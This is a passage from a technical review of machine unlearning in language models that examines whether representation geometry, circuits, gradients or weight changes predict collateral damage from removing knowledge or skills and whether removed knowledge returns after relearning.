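Das and Roy learned that eight directions were nearly enough by running the removal at several ranks, so a sufficient rank is not a forecast either. The eigenvalues of $C_\Delta$ can be computed before any removal, and they could serve as a forecast if capabilities with a few dominant eigenvalues turned out to be easier to remove than others. Testing that would require capabilities with different spectra and different removal outcomes.

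### Nine removals with similar results

The nine combinations of model and topic might seem to provide such a test. In the table, the margin is how far accuracy exceeds 25%, and general performance is an average over five benchmarks, relative to the original model.

| Model | Topic | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Margin removed (%) | General performance kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
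| Qwen3-8B | Biology | 64.8 | 37.8 | 68 | 96.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Cybersecurity | 61.7 | 39.9 | 59 | 95.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Chemistry | 59.9 | 38.9 | 60 | 96.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Biology | 60.9 | 39.0 | 61 | 95.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Cybersecurity | 58.1 | 40.6 | 53 | 95.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Chemistry | 57.2 | 40.0 | 53 | 95.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | Biology | 58.6 | 39.8 | 56 | 95.8 |
| Phi-4-mini | Cybersecurity | 56.3 | 41.4 | 48 | 95.5 |
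| Phi-4-mini | Chemistry | 55.1 | 40.8 | 48 | 95.7 |

Das and Roy did not test whether rank or overlap predicts these outcomes, and there is little variation to predict. General performance differed by only one point across the nine removals, about as much as it varied between runs of the same removal. The share of the margin removed differed more, but it had a rank correlation of 0.93 with accuracy before unlearning. This correlation is largely arithmetic, because every removal ended at about 40% accuracy regardless of where it started. A geometric predictor would have to explain variation that starting accuracy does not.

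Das and Roy's method of choosing settings also made the outcomes more alike. For each combination, they chose the setting that best preserved general performance among those that achieved at least 90% of the greatest forgetting observed. A capability that was harder to remove could have received a higher rank or a stronger intervention and ended up with scores similar to the others. The chosen settings might therefore be a better measure of difficulty than the final scores, but the paper doesn't list them for each combination.

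Das and Roy do tabulate the overlaps between topics, which allows a smaller test. If overlap predicts damage, removing one topic should do the most harm to the topic whose subspace overlaps with it most. In all three models, biology and chemistry had the highest overlap (0.094 to 0.104, compared with 0.082 to 0.097 for the other pairs). But removing either one harmed the other least, with an average loss of 0.40 to 0.55 points, compared with 0.50 to 0.75 for the other pairs. This is the opposite of the prediction, but the differences are too small to count against it, since accuracy varied by about half a point between runs and the overlaps by about 0.02.

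Das and Roy's test of LOCUS with the protection switched off provides better evidence about overlap. At about 43% WMDP accuracy, the model kept 95.7% of its general performance with the protection and 94.8% without it. The gap widened with stronger forgetting. They also removed each stage of the method in turn, and the results suffered most without the stage that selects which parts of the network to edit, more than without the stage that chooses which directions to avoid.

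### Deleting the directions that few texts use

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) compared many more kinds of capability, including skills. It deleted the weight directions associated with reciting training text, then checked what else the model had lost, so none of the capabilities it compared was a target of removal.

Merullo and colleagues sorted weight directions by the curvature of the loss along them. For a weight matrix with inputs $a$ and gradients $g$ at its output, let $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ be the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$, and $u_i$ and $\lambda_i$ those of $\mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$. The curvature along the weight direction $u_iv_j^\top$ is then approximately $\lambda_i\mu_j$. They kept the highest-curvature directions that together made up 60% of the total curvature and deleted the rest,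 editing only three layers of OLMo-2 7B.

The deleted directions were the flat ones, although earlier research had linked memorized examples to sharp curvature. The difference comes from averaging curvature over many texts. Suppose one text in 10,000 has a curvature of 100 along its own private direction, and every text has a curvature of 1 along a shared direction. The average curvature is 0.01 along the private direction and 1 along the shared one, so the private direction looks flat.

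After the edit, the model retained these shares of its original performance:

| Capability | Performance kept (%) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99 |
| Recalling facts from memory | 74–86 |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16 |

The edit reduced some abilities much more than others. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 64.8% when the model had to rely on memory, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% when it could read the relevant Wikipedia page. In one school mathematics problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original model but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. On a harder exam, its mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score hardly changed. Factual recall fell most for rare facts. Accuracy fell by 78%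 of its original value on the chief executives of companies, but changed by a few points at most on the largest cities of countries.

Recitation can be suppressed with less damage to arithmetic than the curvature edit causes. Another method, BalancedSubnet, switches off individual parameters to raise the loss on known memorized passages. It reduced recitation of similar passages to 6%, compared with 3.4% for the curvature edit. But it lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, only from 67.5% to 61.0%, while the curvature edit lowered it to 44.7%. BalancedSubnet was much less effective on memorized quotations outside its training data, and the model still recited 60% of them.

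Merullo and colleagues also found a measure that tracks these losses and can be computed before the edit. They compared how strongly the model's activity on each task engages the flattest half of the directions and the most curved tenth. Tasks that engaged the flat directions more, such as simple addition, lost more. They show this for only a few tasks and give no correlation. The experiment also partly guarantees this result, since deleting directions is bound to hurt the tasks that use them. The measure might not predict damage from a method such as gradient ascent, which changes different directions.

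This is mainly geometry of the weights, but it is linked to representations because the vectors $v_j$ are the principal directions of the layer's inputs (without subtracting the mean). The flat directions are therefore partly those along which representations vary little. Merullo and colleagues didn't measure how many directions each task uses, so their results can't show that arithmetic has a lower rank than logic. Their edit depends on how widely other texts share a direction. They also leave open whether the model has memorized its arithmetic or computes it with precise mechanisms that few texts require.

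### When one skill contains another

An early experiment on rank seemed to give a similar result to LOCUS. In *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Lizzo and Heck (2024) trained a low-rank matrix on a task for each attention matrix in Llama 2 70B, removed the directions it shared with a similar task's matrix, and subtracted what remained from the model's weights. When they removed the ability to answer questions about stories, accuracy fell from 77.8% to 16.7% at rank 1 and to 12.8% at rank 4, and ranks up to 32 did not lower it further. This rank describes a change in the weights, so it isn't directly comparable with the rank of a set of representations.

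Their comparison of two skills is more informative. They removed either plain arithmetic or the word problems of GSM8K, at first without protecting the other skill:

| Skill removed | Arithmetic accuracy (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1 | 48.3 |
| GSM8K | 63.3 | 1.7 |
| Arithmetic | 2.8 | 8.7 |

Removing arithmetic lowered the model's score on word problems by 82%, but removing word problems lowered its arithmetic score by only 36%. The three other unlearning methods in the comparison produced the same asymmetry, so subtracting low-rank matrices doesn't explain it. When Lizzo and Heck protected the shared directions, they could remove word problems and keep arithmetic at 95.6%, but they could no longer remove arithmetic, which stayed at 82.5%.

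They suggest that the arithmetic subspace lies inside the word-problem subspace. If so, the simpler skill is harder to remove cleanly, because it has no directions of its own. An overlap measure can detect this only if it is asymmetric. For example, if arithmetic used 4 directions, all of them among the 16 used by word problems, LOCUS's formula would give an overlap of 1 when measured from arithmetic and 0.25 when measured from word problems.

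Lizzo and Heck didn't measure either subspace's effective rank, and they inferred the nesting from the results. A simpler explanation of the results is that solving word problems requires arithmetic, however a model represents the two.

Li and colleagues found another asymmetry when they tested an unlearning method that prunes the neurons most important to one skill relative to another. It removed mathematics and preserved coding, but when they used it to remove coding, the model produced nonsense after losing only 0.01% of its neurons. They also found that in most layers of Llama-3-8B, the average activity for mathematics problems was nearly perpendicular to that for coding problems. The angle is the same whichever skill is removed, so it can't explain why only mathematics could be removed cleanly.

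The method contributes to the difference too. *Reveal and Release* describes successfully removing coding with mathematics as the retain set, chosen because the two skills activate overlapping neurons. Li and colleagues' method, which shifts the activity of individual neurons while the model runs, also suppressed coding without such a collapse. When they applied it to seven languages, it suppressed English, Spanish and Hindi well, but suppressing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also harmed at least one other language. They attribute this to shared neurons, but didn't check whether the dimension or overlap of each language's activity predicts which languages can be suppressed without harming others.

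### A programming skill and a set of facts

Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, compared removing a skill with removing facts. They used a version of RMU to remove from Qwen3-8B either the ability to write working Perl programs or the knowledge of who directed a set of invented films. A run stopped "cleanly" if it reached the target level of forgetting before exceeding limits on damage to related abilities, such as programming in Python, and to general text.

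When Proud and Fram edited one layer, all five runs stopped cleanly for both targets. When they edited between 3 and 36 layers, at most two runs in five did so for Perl, compared with at least two in five for the film facts. Skills thus seem harder than facts to remove cleanly with broad edits, though the comparison isn't exact because the two targets had different training settings, damage limits and definitions of sufficient forgetting. They also chose the stopping point for Perl afterwards from saved copies of the model, but stopped the film runs as soon as a check succeeded.

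Part of the difference may come from how tests measure a skill. In one run that edited every layer, the share of Perl problems solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps. A program usually fails if any line is wrong, so a gradual loss of skill can look sudden. If a program needs all 20 of its lines to be right, lowering the accuracy of each line from 95% to 90% reduces the share of working programs from 36% to 12%. Proud and Fram didn't measure geometry, so we can't tell from their results whether Perl was harder because it used more directions, because it shared them with other languages, or because a score based on working programs fell too fast to leave many steps at which to stop.

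## Can geometry predict whether removed knowledge returns?

Even a removal that causes little collateral damage may not last. After plain RMU, for example, brief relearning restored most of the cybersecurity knowledge that Llama-3.1-8B had lost. Xiao and colleagues explain this with the spectrum of the forget set's representations, which a developer can compute before unlearning. They argue that unlearning mostly shifts representations along directions of high variance, and that relearning reverses those shifts first.

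### Why high-variance directions might recover first

Xiao and colleagues ran the WMDP-Cyber forget set through the original model and found the principal directions $v_k$ of the activity in each layer, with variances $\sigma_k^2$. The first few directions held most of the variance. They then compared the representations before unlearning ($h_o$), after unlearning ($h_u$) and after relearning ($h_r$). The share of the shift along $v_k$ that relearning reverses is

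$$R_k=\frac{\langle h_u-h_r,\,v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u-h_o,\,v_k\rangle},$$

which is 1 for a full reversal and 0 for none. Gradient ascent caused its largest shifts along the leading directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of them. Shifts along low-variance directions were small and recovered much less. The pattern was similar with NPO and RMU, and with a quarter of the forget set.

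$R_k$ is available only after relearning, but Xiao and colleagues also give a formula that forecasts it from the variance:

$$R_k\approx1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T).$$

Here $T$ is the number of relearning steps and $c$ is a positive constant. If $cT=3$, a direction with variance 1 recovers 95% of its shift, one with variance 0.1 recovers 26%, and one with variance 0.01 recovers 3%. The last would need 100 times as many steps to reach 95%. A developer wouldn't know $c$ in advance, so they could use the spectrum to rank directions by how fast they recover, but not to predict how much each recovers after a given number of steps.

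A single linear layer shows where such a formula can come from. Suppose unlearning has changed the layer's weights from $W_o$ to $W$, and relearning trains the layer to reproduce its original outputs. If the inputs have mean zero and covariance $C$, a gradient step of size $\eta$ on half the squared error changes the remaining difference $E=W-W_o$ to

$$E(I-\eta C).$$

Since $Cv_k=\sigma_k^2v_k$, the difference along $v_k$ shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta\sigma_k^2$ at each step. After $T$ small steps, about $\exp(-\eta\sigma_k^2T)$ of the original difference remains. Inputs that vary widely along a direction expose errors there, so training corrects those errors quickly.

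To extend this to a deep network, Xiao and colleagues assume that representations change linearly with the weights:

$$h_\theta(x)\approx h_o(x)+J(x)\,\Delta\theta,$$

where $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the representation with respect to the weights. They also assume that a training step on one text moves the representations of all texts by the same amount, which is exact only for an infinitely wide network. Finally, the relearning texts must vary along the same main directions as the forget set.

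Even with these assumptions, the derivation has a gap. It shows that the relearning gradients along a direction and the shift that relearning has to undo both have a typical size proportional to $\sigma_k$, which would make their ratio the same in every direction. The exponential formula also requires the correction to depend on the remaining error and the variance, as it does in the linear layer. But the linear layer's result concerns directions in its inputs, while the main measurements concern outputs. The measured pattern therefore supports the formula better than the proof does.

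A separate argument suggests that relearning might not recover low-variance directions, however long it lasts. Let $\rho_k$ be the share of the variance along $v_k$ that texts on the same subject have in common. With a batch of $B$ texts, the relearning gradient has a signal-to-noise ratio of about $\sqrt{B\rho_k/(1-\rho_k)}$. For 16 texts, that is 12 if $\rho_k=0.9$ and 0.4 if $\rho_k=0.01$. Xiao and colleagues assume that $\rho_k$ is close to 1 for high-variance directions and close to 0 for low-variance ones, which encode details specific to each text.

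### Unlearning along low-variance directions

If this account is right, unlearning should last longer when it works along low-variance directions. Xiao and colleagues tested this with Minor Component Unlearning (MCU). Before computing the unlearning loss, MCU removes the parts of each representation that lie along the mean and the strongest principal directions. Xiao and colleagues added MCU to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which pushes the output of each token-processing block towards a right angle with its original value. They also combined MCU with CIR, which filters dominant directions out of the weight updates.

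The forget sets were two topics from WMDP and a collection of facts, the dates of twentieth-century events. As in Deeb and Roger's test, the researchers relearned on part of the forget set and measured accuracy on the rest. The table shows accuracy after relearning, in per cent:

| Forget set | Base method | Alone | With MCU | With CIR | With CIR and MCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | RMU | 54.6 | 53.9 | 50.5 | 43.3 |
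| WMDP-Cyber | MLP Breaking | 55.8 | 52.0 | 37.2 | 31.6 |
| WMDP-Bio | RMU | 49.8 | 48.7 | 47.6 | 39.5 |
| WMDP-Bio | MLP Breaking | 58.8 | 57.5 | 29.7 | 26.4 |
| Event dates | RMU | 64.3 | 54.9 | 37.4 | 33.7 |
| Event dates | MLP Breaking | 51.5 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 30.9 |

MCU lowered relearned accuracy in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 3 points on its own and 6 points on top of CIR. CIR without MCU lowered it by an average of 15.5 points, so most of the improvement came from CIR's filtering of the updates. One likely reason for MCU's smaller effect is that it only determines which directions the loss penalises, and the resulting weight changes can still shift the dominant directions. In *Spectral Unlearning*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) also reduced recovery by changing the update rule, so that it treats each weight matrix as a whole.

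Some of these models had forgotten less to begin with. With RMU and CIR on WMDP-Cyber, accuracy before relearning was 28.0% without MCU and 31.7% with it. Xiao and colleagues therefore also compared runs of MLP Breaking with CIR at almost equal forgetting. After relearning, accuracy on WMDP-Cyber was 38.9% without MCU and 32.6% with it, and accuracy on WMDP-Bio was 29.6% without MCU and 25.4% with it. The MCU runs needed more unlearning steps to reach that level of forgetting (208 compared with 96 on WMDP-Cyber, and 231 compared with 154 on WMDP-Bio), so longer training may explain part of the difference.

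A control experiment gives better evidence that the dominant directions matter. On WMDP-Cyber, removing the dominant directions from the loss lowered accuracy after relearning from 37.2% to 31.6%. Removing 32 middle-ranked directions or 32 random ones left it almost unchanged, at 36.9% and 37.6% respectively. The results on WMDP-Bio followed the same order, with smaller differences.

Other results fit the theory less well. On WMDP-Bio, removing only the mean and the strongest principal direction raised relearned accuracy from 29.7% to 36.7%, although the theory predicts a decrease. Removing 4 to 32 directions lowered it to 24–26%. Sharpness-aware minimization, which seeks weights where small changes hardly affect the loss, did better than MCU on WMDP-Cyber when added to MLP Breaking and CIR (28.5% compared with 31.6%), but MCU did better on the other two forget sets. A method can therefore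 make unlearning last longer without using the spectrum.

### Dispersion and effective rank

In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) propose measures for finding knowledge that remains in a model after unlearning. These measures require only the unlearned model and no relearning. They take a question about a concept and replace its names with invented ones, such as "Alex Ryden" for "Harry Potter". They then subtract the model's representation of the altered question from its representation of the original. The difference vector should contain mostly what the model associates with the original name.

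They expected these vectors to point in similar directions if the model knows the concept and to scatter if it doesn't. To measure scatter, they divided the vectors into ten groups, averaged each group, scaled the averages to length one and computed the mean squared distance $D$ between them. $D$ is 0 if the scaled averages all coincide and 2 if they are all perpendicular to each other.

A theorem in the paper links this kind of dispersion to effective rank. For $n$ vectors of length one, let $G$ be the matrix of cosines between every pair, and let $r$ be the trace of $G$ divided by its largest eigenvalue. The trace is $n$, so the largest eigenvalue is $n/r$. If the average cosine between different vectors is $\bar c$, then $D=2-2\bar c$. The largest eigenvalue is at least the sum of all the entries of $G$ divided by $n$, which is $1+(n-1)\bar c$. Combining these gives

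$$D\ge\frac{2n}{n-1}\left(1-\frac1r\right)\ge2-\frac2r .$$

An effective rank of 2 thus means $D$ is at least 1, and a rank of 10 means it is at least 1.8. But a large $D$ doesn't imply a high rank. If half the vectors point one way and half point the opposite way, the effective rank is 1 but $D$ is about 2. A low rank guarantees a tight cluster only if no cosine is negative. The theorem is about vectors in general, so experiments are needed to determine whether ignorance makes them scatter.

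Peleg and colleagues tested this on ten models with 96 questions about Harry Potter and 100 about TOFU's invented authors, whom the models could not know. In all ten models, dispersion was higher for the questions about invented authors. The average gap in $D$ was about 19 times the typical variation between models, but the researchers had chosen the layer that best separated the two sets of questions. In three later analyses of nine models, the gap was 0.7, 1.6 and 3.0 times the variation.

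The names may explain part of this gap. The Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, so anonymising them involves the same few substitutions each time. The TOFU questions were sampled at random from a collection about 200 authors, so they probably involve almost 80 of them. Their difference vectors might therefore scatter more even if the model knew every author. Comparing one real author with one invented author would be a fairer test.

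### Does dispersion predict recovery?

Peleg and colleagues then applied five unlearning methods to three models, with Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare as the topics to remove. They measured the geometry after unlearning and used several tests to see whether the knowledge was still recoverable. These included giving the model examples in the prompt, searching for a prompt that elicits the answer, and altering activations while the model runs. The table shows rank correlations with recovery across 44 or 45 runs:

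| Measure after unlearning | Examples in the prompt | Prompt search | Altered activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between group averages ($D$) | **−0.51** | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Rényi-2 entropy of difference vectors | −0.22 | 0.22 | **0.48** |
| Rényi-2 entropy of ordinary representations | 0.05 | **0.45** | 0.27 |

Only the values in bold were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. None of the measures predicted more than one kind of recovery, and the sign of the correlation depended on the test. More dispersion was associated with less recovery from examples in the prompt, but higher entropy was associated with more recovery in the other two tests. Peleg and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that examples work by reviving a single coherent direction, while recovery in the other tests is easier when many directions are available. A fourth test, based on the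 probabilities the model gives to forgotten text, showed no significant correlation.

The result for examples in the prompt is weaker than −0.51 suggests, because there was little recovery to predict. Accuracy matched the baseline exactly in 23 of 44 runs and differed by one to three questions out of 25 in the others. The correlation may also reflect differences between topics. Shakespeare had the lowest dispersion in all three original models (0.38 to 0.42, compared with 0.51 to 0.59 for the other topics). Its average dispersion was still the lowest after unlearning, and it was the only topic for which examples raised average accuracy. Comparing runs within each topic would show whether the damage done by unlearning helps predict recovery.

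Measuring each layer separately produced much stronger correlations. One measure of dispersion at layer 29 correlated at −0.85 with recovery by prompt search, and a covariance measure at layer 28 correlated at −0.89 with recovery from examples. But these values come from only 11 and 15 runs, and they are the strongest results from a search over 4,224 combinations of layer, measure and test.

The −0.85 result has a p-value of 0.0008. If the search contained no real relationships and its combinations were independent, about three combinations would reach that level by chance. The −0.85 result narrowly passed one correction for multiple tests and narrowly failed another, while the −0.89 result passed both. However, a measure at layer 0, the model's initial word vectors, correlated almost as strongly with recovery from examples (−0.86). At that layer, the model has not yet retrieved any knowledge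 about the question, so a difference between topics or their names is a more likely explanation.

### Distance from the original model

Another approach is to measure how far unlearning has moved the representations. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) compares the original and unlearned models on the same texts. Its measures include the cosine between the two models' strongest principal directions and centered kernel alignment, which compares the similarities between texts in one model with those in the other. Its summary measure, the mean PCA distance, tracks how far the average representation moves in the plane of the original model's two strongest directions, averaged over layers.

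In one study, researchers used gradient ascent to remove scientific abstracts and program code from Yi-6B in 100 successive requests, then briefly retrained the model on the forgotten texts. The model's original accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

| Learning rate | Distance before relearning | Forget accuracy, before / after relearning (%) | Retain accuracy, before / after relearning (%) |
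|---|---|---|---|
| $3\times10^{-6}$ | 9.6 | 16.8 / 80.8 | 14.4 / 65.2 |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 11.5 | 9.1 / 80.0 | 6.2 / 65.0 |
| $3\times10^{-5}$ | 133.2 | 0.0 / 2.1 | 0.0 / 1.8 |

All three models looked ruined before relearning, but the distance distinguished the one that stayed ruined from the two that recovered. Xu and colleagues conclude that distance predicts recovery if the relearning test stays the same. They report similar patterns in other models and for a skill, mathematical reasoning.

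However, the table covers only three settings, and the learning rate alone predicts the outcome equally well. The model that didn't recover had also lost its retained knowledge, so the distance may reflect general damage to the model rather than lasting removal of the forget set. The other two ended with higher forget accuracy than the original model. Some of that accuracy must have come from learning the texts again, so their recovery doesn't prove the knowledge had stayed in the weights.

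Similar distances can also precede very different outcomes. Xu and colleagues used a method that updates only the most influential weights, which lowered forget accuracy to 37.8% and retain accuracy to 55.9%, with a distance of 11.8. Relearning raised forget accuracy only to 46.9%, whereas performance had fully recovered from a distance of 11.5 in the earlier experiment. But this time they retrained the model on retained texts instead of the forgotten ones. They call the result "seemingly irreversible", but in their main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

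These distances also show a limit to the theory of Xiao and colleagues, which predicts fast recovery along the strongest directions. Relearning removed 78% and 88% of the distance at the two lower learning rates, but only 21% at the highest. The theory assumes that representations change linearly with the weights, which is unlikely to hold after a change as large as the one at the highest rate.

### Traces that remain readable

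In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of removed knowledge in 398 models unlearned on TOFU with eight methods. They translated middle-layer representations into words and checked whether a forgotten author's name ranked among the top ten, counting only questions where the model didn't produce the name in its output. The score is 0 for a model that never learned the facts and 1 for the original model, and 85% of the unlearned models scored above 0.

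Song and colleagues retrained a sample of these models on facts about some forgotten authors, then tested them on facts about others. Models with higher scores needed fewer relearning steps to recover, with a rank correlation of −0.70. The link was weaker, at 0.33, after they controlled for forget quality and general usefulness. The score couldn't identify which individual facts would return. When the researchers trained models to lower the score, more knowledge came back after relearning, because the training had hidden the knowledge from the measurement instead of removing it.

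How quickly removed knowledge returns depends on more than whether the representations still contain readable traces of it. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes a network that learned an artificial grammar and then lost some of its rules through further training. The longer that training lasted, the more steps the network needed to relearn the rules. This slowdown began while a simple classifier could still read the lost rules from the representations almost perfectly. The network had learned to give the rules less and less probability, and relearning had to undo that as well.

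### Would a low-rank forget set return faster?

Song and colleagues' scores and Peleg and colleagues' dispersion measures require a model that has already undergone unlearning, and Xu and colleagues' distances require the original model as well. Only the spectrum is available early enough to forecast whether knowledge will return. Xiao and colleagues use it to compare directions within a forget set, but their formulas also imply a prediction about which forget sets contain knowledge that will return.

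In their theory, the squared shift that unlearning causes along each direction is roughly proportional to the variance there. If $p_k$ is a direction's share of the total variance, the average recovery, weighted by squared shift, is

$$\bar R=\sum_k p_k\left(1-e^{-c\sigma_k^2T}\right).$$

If three forget sets each have a total variance of 4 and $cT=1$, average recovery is 98% when all the variance lies in one direction, 69% with the spectrum (2, 1, 0.5, 0.5), and 63% with four equal variances. A low-rank forget set should therefore return faster than a higher-rank one with the same total variance, even if its low rank made it easier to remove without collateral damage. Testing this would require many forget sets with different spectra, all forgotten equally and given the same relearning test, whereas Xiao and colleagues used three forget sets. The test would also need to measure the model's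 answers, since a representation can move most of the way back without the correct answer returning.

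## Do circuits, gradients or weights predict better than geometry?

Researchers have also tried to predict the outcome of unlearning from the pathways a model uses to produce an answer, from the gradients of its loss, and from the weights that unlearning changes. These predictors concern different outcomes and become available at different times:

| Predictor | What it needs | When it is available | What it predicts |
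|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits (CUD) | The pathways behind each answer, and trial unlearning runs | After the trial runs | Which examples survive unlearning |
| Gradients (unlearning gradient sensitivity) | Each example's gradient, and the curvature of the loss | Before unlearning | How far the weights must move to remove an example |
| Weights (FRAG) | The weights before and after unlearning, and some activations | After unlearning | Whether the knowledge returns |

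Most of the tests remove facts or image classes, and none isolates a skill.

### Circuits

A circuit is the part of a network that produces a particular answer. It consists of edges, which carry the output of one component (such as an attention head) to a later one. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses circuits to score how hard each example is to unlearn.

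They first estimate how much an answer depends on each edge. If altering the input changes the earlier component's output by $\Delta a_u$, the effect on the answer's probability $m$ through the later component's activation $a_v$ is roughly $\Delta a_u\cdot\partial m/\partial a_v$. The edges with large effects make up the circuit. The score, called CUD, then takes three steps:

- Run trial unlearning with gradient difference to find the examples with the highest loss afterwards (easy) and the lowest (hard). Repeat with five random seeds and keep the examples that come up every time.
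- Extract the circuits of both groups from the original model, as an easy and a hard reference.
- Measure the similarity of each example's circuit to the easy reference ($s_E$) and to the hard one ($s_H$), and compute

$$\text{CUD}=\frac{1-s_E}{(1-s_E)+(1-s_H)}.$$

An example with similarities of 0.8 to the easy reference and 0.6 to the hard one scores 0.2/0.6, or 0.33, on a scale from 0 (easy) to 1 (hard).

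Cheng and colleagues used the scores to choose easy and hard forget sets from TOFU, then unlearned each with unchanged settings. The table shows unlearning efficacy, which is 100 minus the word overlap with the correct answers. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that doesn't use the original model as a reference.

| Method | Default forget set | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 43.4 | 50.4 | 33.2 |
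| NPO | 54.0 | 57.9 | 35.7 |
| SimNPO | 65.5 | 67.3 | 47.9 |
| UNDIAL | 68.3 | 68.6 | 57.9 |
| Average | 57.8 | 61.1 | 43.7 |

The average drop on the hard set was 14.1 points with cosine similarity, and 12.8 and 10.6 points with two other similarity measures. Performance on retained facts was also about two points lower than with the default set. Because both forgetting and retention were worse, a difference in unlearning strength can't explain the result.

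CUD is only partly a forecast, because finding its reference examples requires unlearning the forget set several times. Building the references for 400 questions took about an hour. The examples that resisted the trial runs also have circuits close to the hard reference, so they probably end up in the hard set. A better test of the circuits would compare CUD's hard set with one chosen directly from the trial results, or from each example's loss in the original model. Cheng and colleagues give only one efficacy score from before unlearning (22.0), so the hard examples may have been better memorized at the start.

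They rule out text length as an explanation (its correlation with CUD was −0.02). They also compare CUD with an earlier difficulty score, under which an example is hard if small changes to the weights hardly affect its probability. The correlation was −0.27, so examples that are hard by one score tend to be slightly easier by the other, and at most one of the scores can be a good general measure of difficulty.

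Easy circuits seemed to rely more on early layers and hard ones on late layers. For example, the edge from token-processing block 2 to block 6 appeared in 46.6% of easy circuits and 22.6% of hard ones. The published percentages are all consistent with groups of 75 examples. In groups that size, chance alone would produce a gap this large in about one edge in 500, and the network has more than 380,000 possible edges, though most may never be used. The contrast between early and late layers is more convincing than any single edge because it holds across most of the listed edges.

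Cheng and colleagues suggest that easy examples depend on a "relatively low-dimensional" set of mechanisms. They infer this from how often the circuits reuse the same edges, and didn't measure the effective rank or intrinsic dimension of any representations.

### Gradients

Pan, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *On the Misalignment Between Data Learnability and Forgettability in Machine Unlearning*, estimate how far the trained weights would move if one example had never been in the training set. Their unlearning gradient sensitivity is

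$$\text{UGS}(x,y)=\lVert H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(x,y)\rVert ,$$

where $\nabla_\theta L$ is the gradient of the example's loss and $H$ is the Hessian of the average loss over the training set. Dividing by the number of training examples gives the approximate shift in the weights. The inverse Hessian means that a gradient of length 1 contributes 0.1 along a direction with curvature 10, but 10 along a direction with curvature 0.1. For gradients of equal size, an example therefore anchors the weights most strongly where few other examples constrain them. Merullo and colleagues found that language models recite memorized text using weight directions that are flat in the same sense.

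A developer can compute the score before unlearning, but only approximately, because the Hessian of a large model is too big to invert. The score is also zero for any example the model fits perfectly, however much that example shaped the weights during training.

Pan and colleagues compared how quickly a model learned each example with the number of unlearning steps needed to remove its influence. They used small networks trained on two image datasets (CIFAR-10 and MNIST) and on film reviews. Across 60 runs, the rank correlations were weak and inconsistent, mostly between −0.2 and 0.2, so learning speed barely predicted how hard an example was to remove. Pan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the examples easiest to learn are often the hardest to delete.

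Their experiments offer some evidence that sensitivity itself matters. They added one penalty during training to even out the sensitivities and another to align them with learning speed. On CIFAR-10, the penalties cut the time for later unlearning from 3.84 to 1.04 seconds and left accuracy almost unchanged. Because the two penalties were used together, the result doesn't isolate the effect of sensitivity. The method also requires control over the original training.

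Pan and colleagues also come close to comparing curvature with geometry. A measure of each example's curvature correlated at 0.57 with difficulty of removal, accounting for about 32% of the variation. The distance that an example's representation travelled during training, measured in the plane of two principal directions, accounted for 41%. However, the paper uses the same symbol for ease and difficulty of removal, and it is unclear whether these figures concern measured difficulty of removal or the sensitivity score. Calculating the distance also requires a record of the whole training run.

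*Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning* (2025) proposes a related score for models trained with noisy gradient descent. The score gives an upper bound on how much the distribution of trained models would change if one example were left out of training.

### Weights

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, argue that whether unlearned knowledge returns depends more on which weights moved than on how far they moved from their original values. As a demonstration, they added random noise to a 14-billion-parameter model until its weights had moved almost as far as in a real unlearning run. Its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%.

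Their alternative is the forget–retain alignment gap (FRAG). They run 128 forget texts and 128 retain texts through the original model, and record how strongly each input $j$ to a layer is active on average, as $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$. The weight $W_{ij}$ then gets two importance scores,

$$F_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r},\qquad R_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f}.$$

After unlearning, they square the change in every weight to get $D$ and calculate

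$$\text{FRAG}=\cos(F,D)-\cos(R,D).$$

A high score means that unlearning mostly changed weights that matter for the forget set and not for the retain set. Such changes should last because a weight's gradient is proportional to its input. If an input is inactive on retained text, further training on that text can't change the weights attached to it. The argument is weaker if someone retrains the model on the forgotten text, which activates those inputs again.

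Chen and colleagues tested FRAG on TOFU with five unlearning methods, three forget-set sizes and two Llama-3.2 models. They retrained each unlearned model on forgotten and retained facts together, then measured how much more of the forgotten text it could complete. Across the 30 runs, they report that recovery had a rank correlation of −0.78 with FRAG and −0.36 with the distance the weights moved. One of the five methods, FRP, was their own and prunes weights using the same two importance scores. Excluding FRP, they report correlations of −0.74 for FRAG and −0.10 for distance.

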